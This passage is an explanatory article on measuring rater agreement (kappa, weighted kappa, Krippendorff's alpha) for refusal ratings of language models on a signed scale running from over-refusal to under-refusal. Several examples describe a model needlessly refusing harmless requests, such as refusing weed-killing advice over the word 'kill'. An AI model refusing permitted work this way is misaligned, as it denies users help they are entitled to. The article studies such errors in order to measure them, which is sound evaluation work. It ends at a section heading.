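# Measuring rater agreement on scales whose two ends are opposite errors

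## Agreement coefficients and refusal ratings: the basics

An agreement coefficient is a statistic that summarises how closely two or more raters' independent ratings of the same items match. Clinicians use these coefficients to check whether two doctors read the same test result alike, and social scientists use them to check whether two coders sort the same texts alike. People who evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots, use them similarly for ratings of refusals, among other things.

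A language model that serves the public has to refuse some requests and answer the rest, and it can err in two ways. Over-refusal means refusing, or needlessly restricting, help with a request that the model should answer. For example, a user asks how to kill weeds between paving stones, and the model refuses because of the word "kill". Under-refusal, or unsafe compliance, means giving help that the model should have withheld, such as writing an email that poses as a bank to collect passwords.

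Simple software is poor at telling these cases apart. A search for stock apologies will flag a response that apologises and then helps anyway, and it will miss a response that never refuses but is too vague to use. Evaluators therefore write a rubric, a set of criteria for each rating, and ask people to apply it. Because human rating is slow and expensive, they often give the same rubric to an LLM judge, a language model that rates other models' responses. They then have to check the judge's ratings against reference labels, which are human or consensus ratings of the same responses.

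That check assumes that human experts can apply the rubric consistently. If they cannot, a judge that reproduces one expert's ratings may have learned little beyond that expert's habits, as Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. Jarmak cites a project by Cemri and colleagues (2025) in which six annotators labelled examples, discussed their disagreements and revised the categories until their agreement coefficient reached 0.88, before the team tried an automated annotator. Agreement does not establish that the ratings are correct, because two judges that pass every response would agree perfectly without detecting any bad ones.

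### From raw agreement to kappa

Suppose two raters mark 100 responses as pass or fail, where a fail can be an error of either kind. The counts below come from Jarmak, whose example is about graders in general.

| | Rater B: pass | Rater B: fail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Rater A: pass** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Rater A: fail** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The raters agree on 90 responses, so observed agreement is 0.90. Much of that agreement would arise by chance. If each rater still passed 90% of the responses but picked them at random, both would pass a given response with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.82.

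The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 to measure agreement beyond this baseline, as a share of the most that the raters could have achieved beyond it. The result is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

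Kappa is often easier to think about in terms of disagreement, as Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) recommend in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. The raters disagree on 10% of the responses and would disagree on 18% by chance alone, so kappa is 1 − 0.10/0.18, which is again 0.44. These raters disagree a little more than half as often as two people guessing at the same rates. This is also the version of the formula that extends to ordered scales.

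### When one category dominates

The raters agree nine times out of ten, but their kappa is only 0.44 because they failed so few responses. Each rater failed ten responses, and the other rater agreed on only five of them. The 85 shared passes raise the raw agreement but are weak evidence that the raters can recognise a bad response.

Keeping the ten split decisions fixed, five in each direction, while changing the mix of the other 90 responses shows how large the effect is.

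| Both pass | Both fail | Split | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 65 | 25 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 89 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.095 | −0.05 |

Raw agreement is 90% in every row, but kappa ranges from 0.80 to just below zero because expected disagreement shrinks as the raters put more of the responses into one category. If both raters pass every response, observed and expected disagreement are both zero and kappa is undefined.

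Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants to know. Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish agreement, which is how close two ratings are, from reliability, which is how well a measurement tells apart the members of a particular population. Kappa behaves much like a measure of reliability. When nearly all the responses in a set are acceptable, there are few real differences between them, and a few errors of judgement are enough to obscure those differences. On that view the low value is informative, but it describes the raters and the set of responses together. The same judge can get a high kappa on a set with many failures and a low one on the output of a model that rarely fails.

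Two kappas from sets with different failure rates are therefore not directly comparable, and Jarmak adds that a kappa reported without the category counts omits the quantities that determined it. Refusal evaluations can easily supply these counts by printing the full table of ratings next to the coefficient.

### The signed coding and weighted kappa

A pass/fail table hides which error a rater had in mind. If one rater fails a response for over-refusal and the other fails it for under-refusal, the table counts them as agreeing. A signed coding keeps the information:

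| Code | Meaning |
|---:|---|
| −2 | severe over-refusal |
| −1 | mild over-refusal |
| 0 | appropriate |
| +1 | mild under-refusal |
| +2 | severe under-refusal |

Each code combines three judgements. The verdict is a pass if the code is zero and a fail otherwise. The sign gives the direction, which shows which of the two opposite errors the response made, and the absolute value gives the severity. A simpler version of the scale uses only the codes −1, 0 and +1 and doesn't grade severity.

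With more than two categories, raters can disagree in more than one way, and an evaluator may not want to treat every disagreement alike. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended his coefficient so that each kind of disagreement can count according to its gravity. The evaluator assigns a disagreement weight v(j,k) to every pair of categories j and k, with a weight of zero where the two ratings match. In the notation of disagreement, the coefficient is

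κ = 1 − Do / De

Do = Σ v(j,k) · p(j,k)

De = Σ v(j,k) · pA(j) · pB(k)

where both sums run over all pairs of categories. Do is the observed weighted disagreement, and p(j,k) is the share of responses that rater A puts in category j and rater B in category k. De is the weighted disagreement expected by chance, and it uses only each rater's overall rates, pA(j) and pB(k).

Unweighted, linear and quadratic kappa are all this one formula with different weights. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, define the three schemes as follows:

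- Unweighted kappa, the original coefficient, gives every disagreement a weight of 1.
- Linear kappa uses the distance between the categories, |j − k|.
- Quadratic kappa uses the square of that distance, (j − k)².

On three categories, the linear weights are 0, 1 and 2, and the quadratic weights are 0, 1 and 4. Some software divides them by the largest weight, which gives 0, ½, 1 and 0, ¼, 1. This doesn't change the coefficient, because the same factor appears in Do and De and cancels. A pass/fail scale has only one possible distance, so all three versions give the same value.

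The same 100 responses can show how the weights affect agreement if the raters also record which error they saw. The pass and fail totals stay the same.

| | Rater B: −1 | Rater B: 0 | Rater B: +1 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Rater A: −1** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| **Rater A: 0** | 3 | 85 | 2 | 90 |
| **Rater A: +1** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | 6 | 90 | 4 | 100 |

Two of the five responses that both raters failed now count as disagreements, because the raters chose opposite errors. The ratings for those two responses are two steps apart, and the ratings for ten others are one step apart. Linear observed disagreement is therefore 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.14, and quadratic is 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 0.18. The chance term is calculated from the totals. The expected share of ratings one step apart is 2 × 0.06 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.18, and the expected share two steps apart is 2 ×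 0.06 × 0.04 = 0.0048.

| Coefficient | Weight, one step | Weight, two steps | Do | De | Value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unweighted kappa | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.185 | 0.35 |
| Linear kappa | 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.190 | 0.26 |
| Quadratic kappa | 1 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.199 | 0.10 |

The coefficient drops from 0.35 to 0.10 from one row to the next, even though the ratings are the same. Pairs of ratings at opposite ends of the scale make up two of the twelve observed disagreements but under 3% of those expected by chance, so weighting them more heavily raises observed disagreement (Do) far more than expected disagreement (De).

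On many ordinary scales, by contrast, quadratic kappa is higher than linear kappa, because raters seldom differ by more than one step. *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation* (2026) compares patients' and physical therapists' ratings of exercise difficulty on a five-point scale, and reports a linear kappa of 0.58 and a quadratic kappa of 0.74 for the same ratings. The numbers on an ordinal scale are merely labels, as Vanbelle and colleagues observe, so the analyst has to choose the distances between them, and neither kappa is the true one. The chosen distances may be wrong where the two ends of the scale are opposite errors.

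### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, a scholar of communication, developed a coefficient for content analysis that has the same structure. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011), he writes it as α = 1 − Do/De, with a difference function in place of the disagreement weights. The nominal function assigns 1 to every mismatch, like unweighted kappa, and the interval function squares the difference, like quadratic kappa. Other functions include an ordinal one, which depends on how often raters used the ranks in between.

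Alpha differs from kappa in its chance term. Kappa keeps each rater's rates separate, while alpha pools all raters' ratings and uses the probability that two ratings drawn from the pool would differ. The draws are without replacement, so no rating is paired with itself. The pass/fail table has 200 ratings, 180 passes and 20 fails, so expected disagreement is 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199) = 0.181. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.181 = 0.447, compared with a kappa of 0.444.

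The gap can be wider in small samples. Krippendorff works through an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, agree on six of ten items, with Meg using the category "1" twice and Owen using it four times. Alpha is 0.095 and Cohen's kappa is 0.091, but they are this close only because two corrections in alpha happen to roughly offset each other. When two raters use the categories at different rates, pooling their ratings lowers expected disagreement and hence the coefficient, here to 0.048. The small-sample adjustment, which treats ratings as drawn without replacement, raises it again by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows.

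The choice between separate and pooled rates rarely matters much in samples of a useful size. Vanbelle and colleagues reanalyse an example in which five obstetricians classified 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. Kappa averaged over all pairs of raters was 0.45 with separate rates and 0.44 with pooled ones. One obstetrician called traces abnormal nearly twice as often as the others, and leaving that person out raised kappa with separate rates from 0.45 to 0.75. An outlying rater, or an LLM judge with an unusually strict threshold, deserves more attention than the definition of chance.

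Practical considerations will often settle the matter. Vanbelle and colleagues advise separate rates when the same raters judge every item, which is the usual situation when one judge faces one set of reference labels, and pooled rates when different items have different raters. Alpha also accepts any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings, which suits projects that spread responses over a crowd of annotators. (Gwet's AC1, another popular coefficient, has a chance term of its own.)

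### "Moderate", "substantial" and other labels

Papers that report a kappa often describe it with an adjective. Most of these adjectives come from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents them beside an alternative set from Altman (1991).

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81–1.00 | almost perfect | very good |
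| 0.61–0.80 | substantial | good |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate | moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair | fair |
| 0.00–0.20 | slight | poor |
| negative | poor | no label |

Cutoffs such as 0.41 and 0.61 are conventions and don't follow from the derivation of kappa. Landis and Koch introduced their labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis from the same patient records, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

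Vanbelle and colleagues advise against using the labels at all, partly because an acceptable level of agreement depends on what is at stake. A value high enough for a recreational runner's heart-rate monitor may not be high enough in a hospital. They also object that researchers apply labels made for one coefficient to others that give higher or lower values on the same data. Agreement on the exercise ratings above is "moderate" with linear weights and "substantial" with quadratic weights. Agreement between the two refusal raters is "moderate" on pass against fail, "fair" on the three signed codes with linear weights, and "slight" on those codes with quadratic weights.

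A label also doesn't account for sampling error. For the pass/fail table, the usual large-sample formula gives the kappa of 0.44 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.73. That interval covers everything from "slight" to "substantial" agreement because the table has only a hundred responses and each rater failed only ten.

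## Scales on which the right answer is in the middle

The five signed codes run from −2 (too restrictive) to +2 (too permissive), and each step up means that the response gave more help relative to what the request called for. The codes can also be ordered by quality, in which case 0 is best and quality falls in both directions. The codes −2 and +2 are therefore opposite errors, although both mark a severe failure.

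A scale with this pair of orders is two-sided. Its categories c₁, c₂, …, cₙ run from one end of the scale to the other. Quality must rise with each step from c₁ to some category cₘ that is neither first nor last, and fall with each step from cₘ to cₙ. The errors on either side of cₘ must also be opposites, so that correcting one kind means moving towards the other end. For example, giving more help corrects an over-refusal but makes an under-refusal worse. In the signed coding, cₘ is coded 0.

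The definition counts both −1 and +1 as mild errors but doesn't specify whether they are equally bad. The evaluator has to decide that separately, since a small leak of harmful information may do more damage than a needless warning.

The permissiveness code also depends on the request, because it records the difference between the help the response gave and the help it should have given. A flat refusal is a −2 if the user wants to kill weeds and a 0 if the user wants an email that poses as a bank. A scale that records only the help given, from full refusal to full compliance, is not two-sided, because its best value changes with the prompt and is often at one end.

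### Scales that look similar

A severity scale also grades errors, but it runs from no error at one end to the worst error at the other. Its points are therefore in order of quality, and a large distance between two ratings always means that the raters differed greatly on how bad the response was. Dropping the signs from the signed coding gives a severity scale with the values 0, 1 and 2.

The agree–disagree scale of opinion surveys, often called a Likert scale, resembles a two-sided scale in being symmetrical around a middle category, but it has no correct point. Someone who strongly agrees that their town needs more buses is no more in error than someone who neither agrees nor disagrees. Standard classifications of data don't distinguish the two kinds of scale. A guide from ASTM, an American standards organisation, gives both the Likert scale and the "just-about-right" scale, a two-sided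 format from food testing, as examples of ordinal data, meaning data in ordered categories whose spacing may be unequal.

An evaluator could also treat "over-refusal", "appropriate" and "under-refusal" as three unordered labels, as unweighted kappa does. This preserves whether a response was appropriate and the direction of any error, but discards the position of "appropriate" between the other two. Emergency triage categories are also ordered, and a nurse can rank a patient as too urgent or not urgent enough, but both ends of the triage scale are the right category for some patients.

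### Three ways to compare two ratings

On a two-sided scale, "how much do these two ratings differ?" can mean at least three things. Write the ratings as j and k.

- **Position:** how far apart are they on the scale? The answer is |j − k|.
- **Verdict:** does one rating pass the response while the other fails it? The answer is 1 if exactly one of j and k is zero, and 0 otherwise.
- **Severity:** how much do they differ on how bad the response is? The answer is the difference between the absolute values of j and k, ignoring its sign.

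Four pairs of ratings are enough to show that the answers diverge.

| Pair of ratings | Position | Verdict | Severity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| −2 and +2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 and 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 and +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Measured by position, −2 against +2 is the worst disagreement in the table and −1 against 0 is the mildest. Measured by verdict, −1 against 0 is tied for the worst, and −2 against +2 is no disagreement because both raters fail the response. Measured by severity, −2 against +2 is also no disagreement, but −2 against 0 is twice as large as −1 against 0, while the two are equal by verdict.

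The distance between two ratings' positions differs from their difference in severity only when the ratings are on opposite sides of zero, meaning that the raters reported opposite errors. The distance in position is then the sum of the two severities. For example, a −2 and a +1 are three steps apart in position but one step apart in severity. Of the ten possible pairs of different codes on the five-point scale, four are on opposite sides of zero.

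Each comparison suits a different use of the ratings. Someone who needs to know what share of responses is acceptable can look only at verdicts. Someone choosing the worst failures for urgent review needs severity. A developer who plans to retrain the model also needs direction, because a rating of −2 means the model should help more and +2 means it should help less. Two raters who give −2 and +2 are giving that developer contradictory advice. Averaging their ratings would make this worse by producing 0, a pass that neither rater gave.

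### The "too little/too much" scale in leadership research

Psychologists who study managers have a similar difficulty with ordinary questionnaires. Suppose a subordinate rates how strongly they agree that their manager "takes a methodical approach to getting things done". Strong agreement may mean that the manager is well organised, or rigid and slow. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because the manager may be disorganised or so obsessed with procedure that "methodical" seems too weak a word.

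The too little/too much scale removes the ambiguity by having raters judge the amount directly, on nine points from −4 (much too little) through 0 (the right amount) to +4 (much too much). *The Too Little / Too Much Scale* (Vergauwe, Wille and colleagues, 2017) compares it with agree–disagree scales in two studies, which are also in Vergauwe's dissertation, *Personality and leadership* (2017).

In the first study, psychology students recruited 204 Belgian leaders. Each leader nominated one subordinate, and 177 of the subordinates completed the survey. The subordinates rated their leader's job performance on 45 items, then rated 24 leader behaviours twice, first on a five-point agree–disagree scale and then on the too little/too much scale. The behaviours covered four leadership styles: forceful (taking charge), enabling (involving and supporting others), strategic (planning ahead) and operational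 (managing the details).

The two formats agreed on only half of the range. Among leaders rated from "too little" up to "the right amount", ratings on the two scales correlated at 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the style. Among leaders rated from "the right amount" upwards, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. When the researchers estimated from the data where the relationship changed, the break was within 0.2 points of zero for all four styles.

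Individual answers showed the same problem. Of the "totally agree" ratings, 67% were paired with "the right amount", but 30% were paired with some degree of "too much". About 11% of the subordinates who disagreed with an item chose "too much" for it. Behaviours rated "the right amount" most often received 4 out of 5 on the agree–disagree scale, not 5.

The second study tested whether the new scale did better only because it had more points. It used nine points for the agree–disagree scale as well, and recruited 244 employed people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The results were similar.

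| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 177 | 244 |
| Points on the agree–disagree scale | 5 | 9 |
| Relation of agree–disagree ratings to performance | straight line | straight line |
| Relation of too little/too much ratings to performance | inverted U | inverted U |
| Coefficient of the squared term for the inverted U | −0.08 to −0.21 | −0.09 to −0.11 |
| Extra variance in performance explained by the too little/too much ratings | 1% to 6% | 1% to 14% |

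A negative squared term means that performance rises and then falls as the behaviour increases. Agree–disagree ratings alone made more of every behaviour look better. The two-sided format added explanatory power only among leaders rated at or above the right amount, where the gain reached 9% for forceful leadership in the first study and 19% in the second.

These results are good evidence that a scale without a marked ideal point can miss errors of excess. The inverted U is weaker evidence about leadership, because the same subordinate supplied both sets of ratings. "The right amount" is a favourable judgement, so a subordinate who thinks well of a manager may give both that rating and high marks for performance. Vergauwe also acknowledges that every rater saw the agree–disagree format first, that the shortened questionnaire made some measures less reliable, and that the first study did not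 check for careless answers, which might explain some of the odd combinations.

Each leader had only one rater, so neither study measured agreement between raters. There is reason to expect low agreement, because a rating on this scale depends on both what the rater observed and how much of the behaviour the rater thinks is right. Two people can observe the same behaviour and disagree about the right amount, which can also vary with the job. *A Method for Capturing Context in the Assessment of Leaders* (Vergauwe, Kaiser and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of strategic thinking, which is critical for a senior executive and much less so for a front-line supervisor. According to Vergauwe, it is still an open question how far raters rely on their own standards and how far on the circumstances of the job.

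The dissertation also recommends that items only describe behavior, since the scale supplies the evaluation. For example, "is pretty good about pacing" becomes "paces". The same advice applies to refusal rubrics. Raters should judge whether there is too little or too much of "the help given", rather than of "sensible caution", which by definition cannot be excessive.

Vergauwe also suggests scoring a trait by averaging its items. This needs more care, because a leader who gets +2 on three items and −2 on the other three would score 0, the same as a leader who does everything in the right amount.

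### "Just-about-right" scales in food testing

Food companies use just-about-right scales to find out whether tasters think a product is too sweet or not sweet enough. ASTM's *Just-About-Right (JAR) Scales* (2009) defines them as measuring an attribute relative to the taster's ideal level, with "just about right" at the midpoint and intensities below and above the ideal at the ends. The usual five-point version has the same values as the signed coding.

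Two averages summarise such ratings, as Jones (2009) explains in *Appendix E* of the ASTM manual. The mean directional deviation keeps the sign of each rating's deviation from ideal, so it shows which side of ideal the product tends to fall on. The mean absolute deviation ignores the signs and shows how far the ratings are from ideal on average. The following example applies both to refusals, using invented counts for four models with 100 responses each.

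| Model | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Mean with signs | Mean without signs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 3 | 92 | 3 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| D | 15 | 10 | 75 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

Models A, B and C all have a signed mean of zero because their opposite errors cancel, although A gets 92 responses right and C only 60. The unsigned mean separates A from the others but doesn't show that D only over-refuses while B errs in both directions. Even together, the two means don't distinguish B from C, because B's ten severe errors in each direction produce the same means as C's twenty mild ones.

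For this reason food researchers usually also report the share of tasters on each side. *The meatball matchup*, a comparison of plant-based and beef meatballs, uses diverging bar charts, with "not enough" on one side and "too much" on the other. 31% of tasters said the soy meatball was not fibrous enough. The equivalent for model B would be 10% over-refusal, 80% appropriate and 10% under-refusal, which takes no more space than a mean and gives much more information.

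The shares show how common each error is but not how much it matters. Food researchers estimate how much each error matters with penalty analysis, for which tasters also rate how much they like the product overall. In *Relationship Between Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices for the Consumption of Spirulina-Enriched Fruit*, tasters rated each attribute of spirulina-enriched juices as too little, just about right or too much, and separately rated their liking on a seven-point scale. The penalty for "too little" is the average liking among tasters who chose "just about right" minus the average among those who chose "too little". The researchers calculated the penalty for "too much" in the same way.

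Analysts then look at the size of the penalty and how many people it comes from. *From By‐Products to Flavored Oils* treated an attribute as a critical target for reformulation if more than 20% of tasters put it on one side of the ideal and their liking was more than one point lower. Keeping the sides separate matters because one attribute can lose points on both. In *The meatball matchup*, the soy-wheat meatball lost points both with tasters who found it too chewy and with those who found it not chewy enough, so a recipe change that pleased one group might displease the other.

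A similar analysis of a chatbot could ask users for a signed rating and a satisfaction score. Suppose 70 of 100 users find the responses appropriate and give them an average satisfaction score of 6 out of 7. Another 22 find them too restrictive and give an average of 3.5, and 8 find them too permissive and give an average of 5.6. The penalties are 2.5 points for over-refusal and 0.4 for under-refusal, and only over-refusal meets the cutoffs from the study of oils. Unlike a taster, who has to eat the bad meatball, a user who asks for a phishing email is not its victim. Satisfaction scores can therefore measure the harm from over-refusal, but they will usually understate the harm from under-refusal.

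In food testing too, the product rated closest to the midpoint may not be the one people like most. An article in Quirk's, a market research magazine, describes an experiment by Epler, Chambers and Kemp (1998) with five lemonades that differed in added sugar. The experimenters could pick the recipe whose sweetness was rated closest to "just right" or the one whose sweetness people liked most. According to the article, these two methods often lead to different choices. A rater who gives a 0 is therefore judging the amount to be right by some standard, which a refusal rubric has to state.

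### Responses that are hard to place

Some responses err in both directions at once. Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products are unsafe to store together. The response lectures the user for asking and omits the list, then justifies the refusal by describing how someone could use such products to poison a room. It leaves out safety information the user should have had and also includes harmful detail the user didn't ask for.

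No single code fits a response that makes both opposite errors. One fault deserves a −2 and the other a +2, but their average is 0, which would mark the response as correct. Signed coding assumes that each response has only one position on the scale. Food testers avoid this problem by using a separate scale for each attribute. For example, tasters found a soy-wheat meatball too chewy and lacking in fat, savouriness and moisture, and the researchers never had to combine those complaints into one number.

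An evaluator can do the same by rating the two errors on two scales. If the project must keep a single scale, the rubric needs a rule for items with both errors, such as recording the more serious one and adding a flag for the other. Without a rule, two careful raters could notice the same faults and still record −2 and +2, the largest disagreement in position that the scale allows. The flags also show how often both errors occur together, and if this is common, a single scale is unsuitable.

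Some lectures don't create this conflict. If a user asks for the fake bank email and the model lectures about fraud for three paragraphs before writing it, the response is an under-refusal. It isn't also an over-refusal, because the model shouldn't have fulfilled the request. The lecture is a fault of tone, which the scale doesn't cover.

Raters may also disagree because a request is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked phone without the passcode, and the response explains how to reset the phone, which erases it, but declines to explain how to reach the data. A rater who imagines a forgetful owner may code this −1, because the owner wanted the photographs back. A rater who imagines a thief may code it +1, because a reset makes a stolen phone usable. A third may think the response gave the right amount of help and code it 0.

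All three raters would describe the response the same way. They disagree about how the request should have been answered, so more training in reading responses won't resolve the difference. The rubric could help by specifying which reading of the request to assume, or by having raters judge the response against the range of people likely to send that request. Until it does, each rater will treat the two ends of the scale as opposite errors but put the zero point in a different place.

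Raters are also tempted to use 0 as a halfway mark for partial refusals, but giving half the help is an over-refusal when the request is harmless and may be an under-refusal when it is harmful. A 0 means that the response was right, not that the rater is unsure, which is what the middle of an agree–disagree scale often means in practice. Raters who can't decide need a separate option outside the scale, which the analyst can treat as a missing rating.

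Finally, an evaluator may want to accept more than one point. On a seven-point scale, −1 could mean that a response is a little cautious but acceptable, and +1 that it is a little generous but acceptable. The best category cₘ in the definition then becomes a run of neighbouring, equally good categories, with errors still at both ends. If the run reaches an end of the scale, errors remain on one side only, and the result is a severity scale.

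The verdict now depends on whether the code falls in the acceptable zone rather than whether it is zero. Severity is now the code's distance from the nearest edge of the zone. Merging the three acceptable points into one turns the seven-point scale back into the signed coding.

| Seven-point code | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Verdict | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
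| Signed code after merging | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

When one rater gives −1 and another gives +1, both accept the response on the seven-point version and differ only in taste, but on the signed coding both reject it for opposite reasons. Applying a standard set of disagreement weights to the raw codes would penalize the two cases equally. Merging the acceptable points before calculating agreement prevents this, but the result no longer shows which way the acceptable responses lean.

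## What weighted kappa measures on a two-sided scale

Researchers who report a weighted kappa mostly use quadratic weights, as do many studies of LLM judges. They usually justify this choice by saying that large disagreements should count for more than small ones. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had three LLM judges score the reasons AI agents gave for investment decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. They chose quadratic weights because a 4 against a 5 is closer to agreement than a 1 against a 5. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for a four-point rubric on classroom chatbots, and *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) gives it for exam marks.

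Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, goes further and calls equal penalties wrong for ordinal data. Caban argues that on a safety rubric, unweighted kappa makes judges who differ by one point look as unreliable as judges who differ by four. In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, Caban found five that applied an unweighted coefficient to ordered categories and counted all five as mismatches. One of them used a scale of −1, 0 and +1.

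The right weights depend on what those three numbers stand for. The argument for distance weights assumes that two ratings further apart always disagree at least as much about how good the response is. This is true if the numbers stand for bad, neutral and good, but not if 0 is the only pass.

That assumption holds on the chatbot rubric, where Riahi and colleagues later counted scores of 3 and 4 as passes and 1 and 2 as fails. That scale has only one boundary between fail and pass, so a 1 and a 4 always give different verdicts. On the signed coding, −1 and +1 are both fails, and the passing scores lie between them.

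*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) describes quadratic kappa as well suited to settings where "score distances are meaningful". Distances on the signed coding are also meaningful, but they measure differences in permissiveness, while evaluators usually want to measure quality.

### Four kappas in one formula

On a three-category scale, two raters can disagree in only two ways. One can pass a response that the other fails, or both can fail it for opposite errors. Let d1 be the observed share of pass-against-fail pairs and d2 the observed share of opposite-error pairs. Let e1 and e2 be the corresponding shares expected by chance, calculated from how often each rater uses each category.

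Give every pass-against-fail pair a disagreement weight of 1 and every opposite-error pair a weight of a. Then Do = d1 + a·d2 and De = e1 + a·e2, and weighted kappa becomes

κ(a) = 1 − (d1 + a·d2) / (e1 + a·e2)

The opposite-error ratio a is the penalty when one rater chooses over-refusal and the other under-refusal, divided by the penalty when one chooses pass and the other fail. Four familiar coefficients differ only in their value of a.

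| Coefficient | Opposite-error ratio a |
|---|---:|
| Pass/fail kappa | 0 |
| Unweighted kappa | 1 |
| Linear kappa | 2 |
| Quadratic kappa | 4 |

With a = 0 the opposite-error terms vanish, which leaves the kappa of the pass/fail table.

Warrens (2013) discusses the same family for three-category scales in general in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*. He advises analysts to ignore the coefficient with a = 0 when the categories are ordered, because it merges the two categories that are furthest apart. That advice is sensible for a scale of low, moderate and high. On a two-sided scale, however, both end categories mean that a response is unacceptable, so merging them shows whether raters agree on which responses are acceptable.

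Each coefficient in the family is a weighted average of two simpler ones. Define

V = 1 − d1/e1

R = 1 − d2/e2

V is pass/fail kappa. R measures how well the raters avoid reporting opposite errors. It is 1 if they never do so, 0 if they do so as often as chance predicts, and negative if they do so more often. Multiplying V by e1 gives e1 − d1, and multiplying R by a·e2 gives a·e2 − a·d2. Adding the two products and dividing by e1 + a·e2 gives κ(a) again:

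κ(a) = (e1·V + a·e2·R) / (e1 + a·e2)

The larger a is, the more of the result comes from R. R also differs from agreement on direction, because a rater can improve R just by giving more zeros, which avoids opposite errors.

### Perfect verdicts and a kappa of zero

Suppose an evaluator checks a judge, called Judge X here, against reference labels for 100 responses.

| | Judge X: −1 | Judge X: 0 | Judge X: +1 | Total |
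|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Reference: −1** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| **Reference: 0** | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| **Reference: +1** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

Judge X passes exactly the responses with a passing reference label, but when it fails a response, it gives the right direction only half the time. The observed share of pass-against-fail pairs is d1 = 0, and the observed share of opposite-error pairs is d2 = 0.20. The shares expected by chance are e1 = 4 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.48 and e2 = 2 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.08. V is therefore 1, and R is 1 − 0.20/0.08 = −1.5.

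| Coefficient | d1 + a·d2 | e1 + a·e2 | Share of weight on R | Value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass/fail kappa | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.20 | 0.56 | 14% | 0.64 |
| Linear kappa | 0.40 | 0.64 | 25% | 0.38 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 | 40% | 0.00 |

These differences could decide what happens to an evaluation. Chang and colleagues decided in advance to publish a headline result if average quadratic kappa was at least 0.4, only a finding about the method if it was between 0.2 and 0.4, and no ranking if it was below 0.2. If a refusal project used the same cutoffs, Judge X would meet the 0.4 cutoff with unweighted kappa, fall between 0.2 and 0.4 with linear kappa, and fall below 0.2 with quadratic kappa, in which case the project would publish no ranking.

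Now compare Judge Y, which never confuses the two errors but is poor at telling good responses from bad ones.

| | Judge Y: −1 | Judge Y: 0 | Judge Y: +1 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Reference: −1** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| **Reference: 0** | 10 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| **Reference: +1** | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

Judge Y passes half of the 40 bad responses and fails a third of the 60 good ones. Its row and column totals match Judge X's, so both judges have the same expected disagreement.

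| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Responses with the correct verdict | 100 | 60 |
| Responses with the correct code | 80 | 60 |
| Responses with the opposite error | 20 | 0 |
| Pass/fail kappa | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Linear kappa | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.00 | 0.50 |

An evaluator who picked the judge with the higher quadratic kappa would choose Judge Y, which gets 40 verdicts wrong, over Judge X, which gets none wrong. Linear kappa is the same for both judges. As a measure of how well each judge identifies acceptable responses, quadratic kappa is thus too low for Judge X and too high for Judge Y.

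### Why the coefficients rise or fall together

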